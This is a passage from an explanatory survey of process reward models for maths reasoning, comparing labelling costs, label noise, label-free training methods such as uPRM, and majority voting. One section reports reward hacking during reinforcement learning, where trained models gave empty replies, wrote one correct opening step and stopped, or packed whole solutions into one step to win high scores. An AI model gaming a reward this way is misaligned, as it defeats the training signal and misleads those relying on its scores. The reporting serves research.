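Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, estimated the cost of labelling from about a million maths solutions written by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models. The average solution had 8.845 steps and 625 tokens. A rollout from the first step is almost a full solution, while one from the last step is very short, so they assumed half the full length on average. With eight rollouts per step, the number of tokens per solution is

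8.845 × 8 × 625 / 2 ≈ 22,100

A prompted judge that reads the solution and writes a critique generates far fewer tokens than rollouts do. Critiques by QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, averaged 1,920 tokens, and the rollouts for one solution take about 11.5 times as many. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the rollouts cost 2.2 cents per solution and the critique costs 0.2 cents.

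But a token from a small model is cheaper than one from a large model. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so if a 7-billion-parameter model writes the rollouts and a 32-billion-parameter model writes the critique, the ratio of computation is

(22,100 × 7) / (1,920 × 32) ≈ 2.5

With a judge of 72 billion parameters, the ratio of rollout compute to critique compute is only 1.1, but it returns to 11.5 if the completer is as large as the judge. Rollouts from a small completer can take about as much compute as a critique from a large judge, in which case the choice depends on which labels are better.

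### Why a wrong step can get a good label

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) compares two PRMs trained on the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with a judge's labels. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first wrong step, the Monte Carlo version had an F1 score of 40.1 and the judge version 46.5. A third PRM, trained on the much smaller PRM800K, scored 56.5.

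Monte Carlo labels worked well on easy problems but poorly on hard ones. On the grade-school questions of GSM8K, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0 and the PRM trained on human labels scored 68.2. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 19.8 and the human-label PRM scored 44.3, even though the human-labeled training set, PRM800K, contains only problems from MATH.

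Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that rollouts estimate whether the completer will eventually reach the right answer, not whether the current step is correct. A capable completer can recover from a wrong step, and any completer can fail after a correct one if the remaining work is hard. Soft labels have the same problem, because a correct step gets a label of 0.25 when only a quarter of the rollouts from it succeed.

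When a solution reaches the right answer despite a faulty step, rollouts from that step are likely to reach it too, so labels based on rollouts can miss the error. In ProcessBench, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the faulty step in only 3.8% of such solutions, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K.

Using a better completer doesn't reliably solve this. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K. Labels from a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for labels from a general model with 32 billion. Wang, Li and colleagues found the opposite in 2023. One possible explanation is that newer models are much better at noticing and correcting earlier mistakes, which makes them worse at exposing a wrong step.

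Best-of-N tests can hide the problem because they only check final answers. When Zhang and colleagues used their PRMs to choose among eight solutions on seven benchmarks, the order was reversed. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. This may partly explain why Wang, Li and colleagues found their own Math-Shepherd labels better than PRM800K for choosing solutions. They gave two other reasons: their dataset was four times as large, and PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4 rather than the open models they tested. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, majority voting scored higher than all three PRMs, at 66.2%, without any step labels.

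### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined rollouts with a judge. Under their consensus filter, a solution stays in the dataset only if both methods put the first error at the same step, or both find no error. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions and discarded about 60%. (Duan and colleagues describe it the other way round, with 40% discarded.)

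A PRM trained on the remaining 40% did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Training on this smaller set takes less time, but labelling the solutions both ways takes far more tokens than using the judge alone, which gave a similar result. Rollouts make up 92% of the estimated tokens for labelling both ways.

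The filter looks more useful at a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues also labelled three million solutions, of which 1.5 million passed the filter. Their released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge that had checked its training data. It also beat majority voting in the best-of-eight test, 67.6% to 66.2%. The direct comparison with judge labels alone used the smaller dataset, so it is hard to tell how much the rollouts contributed to this result.

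Hard and soft labels performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more successful rollouts before labeling a step correct. Results on the unfiltered data got worse as this threshold rose, probably because correct steps in difficult problems often have only one or two successful rollouts out of eight.

A filter can also work without a judge. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labelled steps with a weak completer and a strong one, and kept only the steps on which the two agreed. On solutions to 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate, the strong one's 83.4%, and the labels they agreed on 94.1%. With 5,000 solutions filtered this way, the paper's PRM for problems with images came within 0.3 points of one trained on 300,000 ordinary Monte Carlo solutions, and labelling took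 about a 45th of the processor time. Most of this reduction comes from using less data. Without the paper's other training improvements, 5,000 randomly chosen solutions gave 73.1% on MathVista, a benchmark of visual maths problems, and 5,000 filtered ones gave 74.1%.

### Judges without rollouts: Universal-PRM

*AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces rollouts with prompted judges. It collects solutions from several language models, using different prompts, so that the PRM sees many styles of reasoning. It also uses a language model to divide solutions into steps by meaning, because splitting them at line breaks, as other methods do, can cut an equation in half.

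The judge then assessed every step with access to the right answer, using several prompts, some with different worked examples and some with an instruction to reread the question. The system took a majority vote over repeated judgements for each prompt, then averaged the results across prompts. The labels continue past the first error, unlike those in PRM800K, because Tan and colleagues wanted a PRM that could supply rewards for a complete solution in reinforcement learning. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, Universal-PRM, scored 74.3 on ProcessBench in the comparison by Duan and colleagues.

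### Labelling only the uncertain solutions: ActPRM

Many labels tell the PRM nothing new. Duan and colleagues built a PRM called ActPRM that decides which solutions are worth sending to a judge. It has one shared network with several small output layers, or heads, which start from different random values and so give slightly different scores. The gains levelled off at around 32 heads. For each step, the system calculates the mean score μ and the standard deviation σ across the heads. The solution goes to the judge if either condition holds at any step up to the first predicted error:

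max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95

σ > 0.005

The first condition finds steps where the mean score is too far from both 0 and 1, and the second finds steps where the heads disagree. Suppose the mean scores for the first three steps of Tim's solution are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30. Step 3 is the first predicted error because its score is below 0.5. The larger of 0.30 and its complement, 0.70, is less than 0.95, so the solution goes to the judge. If step 3's mean score had been 0.02 and the heads had almost exactly agreed on all three steps, the system would have skipped the critique. Steps 4 and 5 don't affect the decision.

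To test the rule, Duan and colleagues took 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, with one solution each, and had QwQ-32B label them all. Training on the full set gave an F1 score of 67.3 on ProcessBench. ActPRM reached the same score with half the labels, 3.3 points ahead of random selection, and reached 68.0 with 62.5% of them. Duan and colleagues chose the two thresholds by comparing 12 combinations on ProcessBench itself, which slightly inflates the best result, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

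ActPRM then applied the rule to about 1.06 million new solutions, skipping 47% of them and sending 563,030 to the judge. After training on these as well, it scored 75.0. Screening also takes computation, since the PRM must read every solution. By the same rough measure as before, reading 625 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7% as much computation as writing a 1,920-token critique with a 32-billion-parameter one. For every 100 solutions, the system therefore uses about as much computation as seven critiques to avoid writing 47.

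### What each dataset cost and achieved

The table combines Duan and colleagues' token estimates with ProcessBench scores. All the PRMs have about 7 billion parameters and are based on Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Source of step labels | Solutions labelled | Tokens generated for labels | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | No estimate | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Alibaba's data) | 860,000 | 19.0 billion | 40.1 |
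| One critique each, same solutions | 860,000 | 1.7 billion | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 75,000 | None | 56.5 |
| One critique each, 100,000 different problems | 100,000 | 0.2 billion | 67.3 |
| Rollouts and critique in agreement (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM) | 860,000 | 20.7 billion | 73.5 |
| Critiques from four prompts (Universal-PRM) | 690,000 | 5.3 billion | 74.3 |
| One critique each, uncertain solutions only (ActPRM) | 624,000 | 1.2 billion | 75.0 |

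At $1 per million tokens, the labels for the last three models would cost about $20,700, $5,300 and $1,200. These estimates exclude the cost of generating the solutions, and the figure for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is probably too low. Xie and colleagues list 1.5 million training solutions for the released model, which matches the larger run that began with three million. Labelling three million solutions both ways would take about 72 billion tokens.

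The estimate for Universal-PRM may also be low. It counts one critique per prompt, although the method takes a vote over several, and it includes only about nine tokens for splitting each solution, although the model has to write the whole text out again. The estimate for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM may be too high. All the critique lengths come from QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, while the judge for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was an ordinary chat model that may well have written less.

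ActPRM's 1.5-point lead over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM can't be credited to its selection rule alone, because it also had a better labeller. That labeller, QwQ-32B, scores 81.6 on ProcessBench when prompted as a judge, compared with 61.2 for the judge Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. A developer starting today could choose a much stronger judge than either, and so might get better labels for the same number of tokens.

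The 100,000 NuminaMath solutions give the best score for the labelling effort in the table. Each is for a different problem, while PRM800K has several solutions for most of its 12,000 problems. Duan and colleagues compare the 67.3 from the NuminaMath solutions with 57.5 for the best PRM800K-trained PRM they list, and conclude that variety matters more than the number of step labels. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in who labelled them and which models wrote the solutions. Having QwQ-32B relabel PRM800K would be a fairer test. The first 192 million tokens of critiques gave a score of 67.3, and roughly another billion, with selection, added 7.7 points.

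### Repairing noisy labels

Developers who already have Monte Carlo labels, or lack a strong judge, can try to correct the labels. Xie and colleagues start with the false positives. A language model checks whether each successful rollout reached the right answer by correcting the step in question. If so, the rollout no longer counts as a success for that step. In Tim's case, the one rollout that took the word "each" into account would no longer count as a success, and the hard label for step 3 would change from 1 to 0.

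This leaves sound steps that got a label of 0 because every rollout failed later on. To deal with them, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the corrected labels and let it score the training data. Where the score r differs from the label y by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

new y = r if |r − y| > δ, otherwise y

They then train the PRM again and repeat the process. This method relies on most labels being right already, so that when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the prediction. A mistake that the PRM makes consistently could spread to more labels with each round.

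A reward model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels for 128,000 solutions scored 30.4 on ProcessBench. Removing self-corrected rollouts raised the score to 44.3, and repeated relabelling raised it to 57.4. These are large gains for a completer and a judge with only 7 billion parameters each. But labelling the dataset's roughly one million steps took around eight million rollouts, plus a check of every successful one. Duan and colleagues reached 67.3 with 100,000 critiques from a larger judge.

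Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied how much of a noisy dataset is needed for training. The dataset had 565,000 solutions to problems with images, with 16 rollouts for each of 3.17 million steps. They used the existing labels to rank the solutions, favouring those that mixed correct and incorrect steps, which only 7.7% did, and those whose steps labelled correct had high success rates. A step that succeeds in only one or two of 16 rollouts is often a wrong step that the completer happened to repair. Training on the top-ranked 10% of solutions matched the results of training on the full dataset and used 95.5% less computation.

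A simplified mathematical model in the same paper shows how quickly label noise weakens the training signal. If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, the part of the signal that reflects real uncertainty about a step is multiplied by 1 − 4η. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 60% of that part, and flipping 25% leaves none. Adding more data with the same noise then helps very little. But the saving applies only to training, because the method needs the rollouts for all 565,000 solutions before it can choose among them.

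### Step labels without rollouts

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, get labels from a language model's token probabilities. The model doesn't have to finish the solution. It only calculates how likely it would be to give certain answers before and after reading a step. A good step should make the right answer A more likely, and plausible wrong answers B₁ to B_M less likely. For a problem q and a step s, the score is

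Score = [ln P(A | q, s) − ln P(A | q)] − average over m of [ln P(B_m | q, s) − ln P(B_m | q)]

Suppose the correct answer is $34, the only wrong answer in the comparison is $42, and their log probabilities before step 3 are −3.0 and −2.0 (invented numbers). A step's score is the change in the correct answer's log probability minus the change in the wrong answer's. A correct step 3 changes the log probabilities to −1.0 and −2.5, so it scores 2.0 − (−0.5) = 2.5. The faulty step changes them to −4.0 and −0.5, so it scores −1.0 − 1.5 = −2.5. Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers and average over four phrasings of the prompt, then convert the scores to soft labels between 0 and 1.

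The wrong answers are essential because, with the right answer alone, the trained PRM ranked correct steps above incorrect ones less often than chance. A step can make the right answer more likely without being sound, for example by mentioning the right number.

The method took 16% of the time of eight rollouts per step and generated 2% of the tokens. It also gave better labels. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on 80,000 solutions scored 34.6 on ProcessBench with these labels, against 27.7 with Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions. Labels for early steps were the least reliable, because the model is still far from an answer. Using rollouts for the start of each solution raised the score to 36.8 and took 30% of the time of full Monte Carlo labelling.

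Rollouts are a weak baseline, though. By the averages of Duan and colleagues, one critique uses only about 9% as many tokens as rollouts do, so the saving over a judge is much smaller than the saving over rollouts. Lee and colleagues' PRM is also smaller than the models that score above 70 and was trained on less data, and no one has yet compared their labels with a strong judge's on equal terms. Their method still needs the right answer to every problem, whereas *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) removes the need for both those answers and step labels.

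## Can a step-scoring model be trained without step labels?

Yes, a PRM can learn from labels on whole solutions, or from no labels at all. PRMs trained in these ways have done about as well as more expensive ones at choosing among several solutions. Most are much worse at finding the first wrong step than the best PRMs trained on step labels, although a method from September 2026 has overcome this by having the model write out its checks.

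### Step scores hidden in an outcome reward

An outcome reward model usually has an extra output layer that produces its score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, compute the score from a language model's token probabilities instead. They start with two copies of the same model. One copy, the reference model, stays fixed, while the other learns from solutions labelled right or wrong. The reward for a solution y is

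r(y) = β ln [P_trained(y) / P_ref(y)]

where β is a constant, set to 0.05 in their experiments. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each part, given everything before that part. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the reward splits into one term per step:

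r(y) = Σ β ln [P_trained(step t | earlier steps) / P_ref(step t | earlier steps)]

If q_t is the sum of the first t terms, the reward for step t is q_t − q_(t−1), the amount by which that step changes the sum. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM because it scores steps without being trained on step labels.

Here is a three-step version of Tim's cable bill, with invented log probabilities:

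| Step | ln P_trained | ln P_ref | Step reward | Running sum q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Netflix costs $10 | −8 | −9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2. The bundle costs $10 × 80% = $8 | −26 | −12 | −0.70 | −0.65 |
| 3. He pays $18 and saves $42 | −7 | −5 | −0.10 | −0.75 |

The low reward for step 2 reflects the misread discount, but training acts only on the total, −0.75. With a cross-entropy loss, the model converts this total into a probability that the solution is correct, sigmoid(−0.75) = 0.32, and training lowers that probability because the final answer is wrong. The label doesn't show which step caused the error, so the model has to learn this by comparison with other solutions. Step 1 also appears in correct solutions, so training on them raises its probability, while the misread discount appears mostly in wrong ones.

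Yuan and colleagues also prove that the running sum reflects how the solution is likely to end:

q_t = β ln (average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's completions)

The proof uses the fact that e^(r(y)/β) equals P_trained(y) / P_ref(y) for each completed solution y. The first t steps contribute the same factor to every completion, so that factor comes out of the average, leaving the average of P_trained(rest) / P_ref(rest). Each completion has weight P_ref(rest) in this average. The weight cancels the denominator, so the average equals the sum of P_trained(rest) over all possible completions, which is 1.

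Suppose the reference model could finish a partial solution in two equally likely ways, with rewards of 0.1 and −0.1. The plain average is 0, the maximum is 0.1, and q is 0.066. Soft Monte Carlo labels correspond to the plain average and hard ones to the maximum. Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels are too pessimistic and hard labels too optimistic, so a value in between could be more accurate.

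The theorem is limited because the average it describes is of the model's own reward, not the true correctness of the answers. If the model scores whole solutions inaccurately, its step scores will be inaccurate too. The step scores also share a weakness with rollouts, since they measure a solution's chance of success and not whether the current step is valid.

### What the implicit PRM saves

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 maths problems, sampled eight solutions to each from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and checked the final answers. They trained implicit PRMs on these labels and built their own version of Math-Shepherd from the same data. Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation, measured in FLOPs, for data collection and training, mainly because of its rollouts. Both methods started from the same problems and solutions, so the saving is in computation,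 although the paper's abstract describes it as using less than 1/38 of the training data.

The implicit PRMs then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to competition problems from MATH, written by three models. The best version was trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions and chose correctly 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for Math-Shepherd. A version trained on unpaired solutions with the cross-entropy loss got 48.4%. Choosing by that version's scores alone did worse than majority voting, but using the scores to weight the votes did better. Choosing by the original Llama model's log probabilities, with no reward training, got 45.8%, so the best training added less than five points.

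Yuan and colleagues added Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second round of training, and the average over the nine test settings fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and a different training method might have used them better.

The reference model adds computation to each verdict, because two models must process each solution. In best-of-N sampling, it raised total processor time by about 50% when a 7-billion-parameter model generated the solutions, but by only 10% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Dropping the reference model made little difference to accuracy in these tests.

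Final-answer labels also make the reward model easy to update. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that uses an implicit PRM and keeps training it on the policy model's new solutions.

But implicit PRMs are weak at locating errors. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained one from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 197,000 labelled solutions, and it scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.8 for the same Qwen3 model used as a prompted judge.

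Part of the reason may be that this kind of reward depends on exact wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones that had the same starting model, data and loss. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers. Training raises the probability of particular tokens, but the reward for the same idea in other words can stay the same or even fall. After training on general requests, though, the implicit models matched or beat the ordinary ones on maths and code. Razin and colleagues scored whole answers, so their explanation may not fully apply to steps.

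They also ruled out another explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce correct answers in order to recognise them. In one test, a model had to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. It was 99.3% accurate but couldn't produce a single valid route. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' best implicit PRM solved only 25.8% of MATH problems when answering directly, compared with 45.2% before training.

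### FreePRM: copying the final label to every step

In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a cruder method. They label every step right if the final answer is right, and wrong if the final answer is wrong. They would label all five steps of Tim's $42 solution wrong, although the first two are correct.

To cope with these errors, the PRM divides its probability for each step between "right", "wrong" and a neutral "buffer". During training, probability in the buffer can count towards whichever label the step has, so the model doesn't have to choose between "right" and "wrong" on doubtful steps. If the buffer always counted, the model would soon put all its probability there, so a random draw decides each time whether it counts. The last step has no buffer and gets extra weight in the loss because it is most closely tied to the final answer.

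FreePRM, which is trained without step labels, scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. But its score depends heavily on the training setup. In tests on a fifth of the data, giving the last step a weight of 3 gave a score of 49.1, while weights of 1 and 5 gave 34.3 and 35.9. Training on 40% of the data gave a lower score than training on 20%. Sun and colleagues made these comparisons on ProcessBench itself, so a developer with a new task and no step labels for testing would have trouble finding good settings.

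### Letting the model write before it judges

Fan, Cong and colleagues also train on final-answer labels, but their PRM is a generative verifier. It writes an analysis of the solution, labels each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and the step labels don't affect it.

Suppose the verifier checks Tim's solution eight times, and two of the checks take account of the word "each" and reject the answer of $42. Those two get a reward of 1, against an average of 0.25, so training makes everything in them more likely, including their step labels. The other six become less likely. Careful checking of steps should therefore become more common, as long as it helps the model predict the outcome.

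A theorem in the paper sets out when this should work. In words, it is

information about the steps in the analysis ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before the analysis − uncertainty due to wrong predictions − uncertainty about the outcome once the step labels are known

The guarantee is strong when the outcome is hard to guess at a glance, the predictions are accurate, and the correctness of the steps determines the outcome. It is weaker for tasks such as using software tools, where an attempt can fail because an action is missing rather than wrong. The theorem also doesn't ensure that the model turns this information into correct step labels.

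Training without step labels has often worked in practice. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, higher than any of the PRMs trained on step labels in the previous section. Having the model write an analysis was essential. A related model gained 13.9 points when it wrote one, but only 0.7 when it gave labels alone. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain, since using reinforcement learning to train that model to solve maths problems barely changed its ProcessBench score.

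The method can also fail to teach a model to locate mistakes. With an older 7-billion-parameter model, outcome predictions kept improving while the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A model can predict that an answer is wrong without locating the mistake, for example by solving the problem again. Two PhD-level annotators checked 60 of the trained verifier's analyses and found that it had identified the right step in 47 but explained the error correctly in only 38. Because the verifier writes out its analyses, its verdicts also take more compute than those of an implicit PRM or FreePRM.

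### Training without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without the answer key as well. Their method, uPRM, starts from a general language model's opinion of each step. They insert a "+" after every step before a supposed first error and a "−" after the error itself, then read the probability that the model gives to each mark. If p_t is the probability of "+" after step t, and "+" and "−" are the only options, the score for a first error at step j is

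S(j) = ln(1 − p_j) + Σ ln p_t, summed over the steps before j

For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of ln p_t over all the steps.

Suppose the probabilities of "+" for Tim's five steps are 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.36, and the probability of no error is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.27. The other positions are less likely. Step 3 is therefore the best-scoring choice, even though the model gave that step a 0.60 probability of being correct.

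Scoring one solution at a time this way gives a training-free judge, which the paper uses as its baseline. uPRM scores about 13 solutions together. It joins them into one long text, so the language model reads each solution after the earlier ones and their marks, which act as worked examples. The joint score is the average over the solutions. If the marks follow a sensible pattern, the later ones become easier to predict and the joint score rises.

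A meaningless pattern of labels can also be easy to predict. Marking the first step of every solution wrong, or marking every solution correct, sometimes got a high joint score. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of a batch falls into these two categories.

The PRM is a copy of the same language model with a small set of trainable weights and a new output layer. For each solution in a batch, it proposes where the first error is. The joint score of the proposals is the reward, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely. Another term in the objective keeps the PRM's predictions from becoming certain too early. Once trained, the PRM processes each solution separately and gives its scores in one pass, so a verdict takes no more compute than one from a supervised PRM of the same size.

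### What it costs and how well it finds errors

Gadetsky and colleagues trained uPRM on the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM with the same data and design. The difference is 10 chip-hours, or $30 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

This is far less than the rough estimate of $270,000 for PRM800K's human labels. But using a prompted judge to label all 75,000 solutions would also cost only about $150, at roughly 0.2 cents per critique. The method therefore saves a lot of money only where a developer would otherwise have to pay people, for example because no available judge is good enough.

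The table compares uPRM with two ways of using its base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without training. The written-critique scores come from Sun and colleagues' comparison and use a majority vote over several critiques.

| ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the probabilities of "+" and "−" | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
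| Written critiques with voting | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

uPRM improves on the probability-reading judge by 8.5 to 13.3 points, with the largest gains on the harder problems. But the same model does better still when it writes out its critiques. So uPRM hasn't surpassed its base model as a judge. It has put most of that ability into a scorer that doesn't need to write anything.

### Why ten different PRMs got the same result

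Gadetsky and colleagues then had a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, write eight solutions to each problem in three benchmarks, and used ten PRMs to choose among them. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions next to ProcessBench scores, where available.

| PRM | Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Automatic step labels | 60.8% | 42.1 |
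| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and critique in agreement | 60.6% | 73.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 60.4% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 60.4% | 56.5 |
| Implicit PRM (cross-entropy) | Final answers | 60.1% | – |
| uPRM | None | 60.1% | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM (pairs) | Final answers | 60.0% | – |
| Supervised twin of uPRM | People | 60.0% | – |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 60.0% | 28.4 |
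| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 60.0% | 26.6 |

A perfect scorer would have reached 69.1%. All ten PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, and a single PRM's results on a single benchmark varied between runs by more than that 0.8-point range. Costly step labels made no measurable difference for this job. A PRM with an F1 of 26.6 did about as well as one with an F1 of 73.5.

However, the test makes little use of step scores. Gadetsky and colleagues ranked solutions by the score of the last step only, which they found worked slightly better for uPRM than multiplying all the scores. A PRM can do well on that measure by recognising a plausible final answer. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba also found that existing PRMs often gave the lowest score in a solution to the final-answer step, and took this as a sign that the models had shifted from checking the process to checking the outcome.

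The PRMs may not have beaten majority voting, which the table doesn't include. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used the same solution-writing model and much the same three benchmarks, majority voting fell 9.4 points short of a perfect scorer. The ten PRMs here fell 8.3 to 9.1 points short. The comparison is rough because the two papers seem to have graded some answers differently.

Some scorers are better than others at choosing solutions. On OlympiadBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, the PRMs got between 45.9% and 48.4%, which left plenty of room for improvement because a perfect scorer would have got 60.3%. Fan, Cong and colleagues found larger differences between scorers when a weaker general model wrote the eight solutions. Majority voting got 67.8%, an implicit PRM 68.8%, a PRM trained on rollouts 69.2% and their own verifier 73.3%, while a perfect scorer would have got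 78.1%. But the model behind their verifier had already reached 72.8% as a prompted judge. The extra training added only 0.5 points, so most of the verifier's advantage came from the underlying model's ability to reason.

None of these tests covers proofs or long tasks, where the ability to find a faulty step should matter more.

uPRM was most useful for weak models with many attempts. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 14.6% with one attempt to 31.7% with 256. This was 6.9 points above majority voting, and it required using uPRM to guide a search through partial solutions. With larger models, voting was hard to beat.

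### Which PRM holds up in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because of reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems, with rewards from uPRM, its supervised counterpart or an answer key. In the PRM runs, they set a solution's reward close to its lowest step score to make reward hacking harder.

Training with the supervised PRM collapsed after fewer than 50 of the planned 532 rounds for a 7-billion-parameter maths model, and after several hundred for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The models had learned to give empty or meaningless replies, which the PRM scored highly. With uPRM, both models finished training without any sign of this. The smaller one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% after training with the answer key.

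uPRM didn't always hold up. With a general 7-billion-parameter model, the supervised PRM failed after about 30 rounds and uPRM after about 100. This time the model learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into two cases and ended there, for a reward of 0.99. The step was right, but a PRM that only looks for errors has no reason to object to an unfinished solution. For this model, the reported accuracy comes from the last saved version before the collapse, so the developer would have to notice the problem in time.

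Mixing in rewards from an answer key for 10% of the data didn't reliably help. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the supervised PRM, the collapse came sooner.

To find out why uPRM was harder to exploit, Gadetsky and colleagues used it to label PRM800K, then trained another PRM on those labels with ordinary supervised training. The empty replies disappeared, which suggests that the labels matter more than the training method. The model still exploited the reward by putting its whole solution into a single long step. A bias in human-labelled data might be part of the explanation. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that most steps in PRM800K have positive labels, and that existing PRMs approve too many wrong steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for example, recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. No one has tested whether this bias caused the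 early collapses.

Gadetsky and colleagues say it is still unclear why uPRM is robust, and that it may lag behind the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. Joint scoring also needs a language model that can read a long batch of solutions and judge them sensibly. The researchers suggest using a stronger model for the joint score and training a smaller one as the PRM. That would ease both constraints, but the PRM could still learn the stronger model's consistent mistakes.

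## Can answer votes and token probabilities replace a trained reward model?

Answer votes and token probabilities can sometimes replace a trained reward model. A majority vote often matches a trained PRM at choosing among finished solutions with short final answers. Token probabilities alone usually do worse than a vote, but adding them to the vote can improve it slightly. They are more useful when a large model uses them to steer a smaller model that is still writing its solution.

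### When voting works and when it must fail

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the model's most common answer, right or wrong. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly this happens. If the model has M possible answers, the most common one leads the runner-up by a probability gap γ, and K solutions vote, then

P(vote returns the most common answer) ≥ 1 − (M − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

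Suppose a model has five possible answers to Tim's cable bill problem and gives $34 in 70% of attempts and $42 in 20%. With that gap of 50 percentage points, a vote over 40 samples has at least a 97% chance of picking $34. If the shares were 45% and 35%, the same guarantee would require 1,000 samples. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) uses a similar calculation to explain why more samples soon stop improving the accuracy of voting, even though the chance that at least one sample is right keeps rising.

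*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting does harm on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single attempt, voting among 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 65.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because a few large gains can outweigh many smaller losses. For example, voting loses up to 30 points on a question where 30% of samples give the right answer and 45% give the same wrong one, but gains up to 60 points where the right answer leads with 40%.

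Both models are small, and the Llama model did little better than guessing, so stronger models should be less affected. But even when at least 75% of the samples agreed, the Qwen model's answer was right only 52.5% of the time and the Llama model's only 28.6%. Bahuguna also cites tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. These models got about nine in ten right, but 60% of their errors were on questions where they gave largely the same answer however the question was worded.

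### Self-certainty

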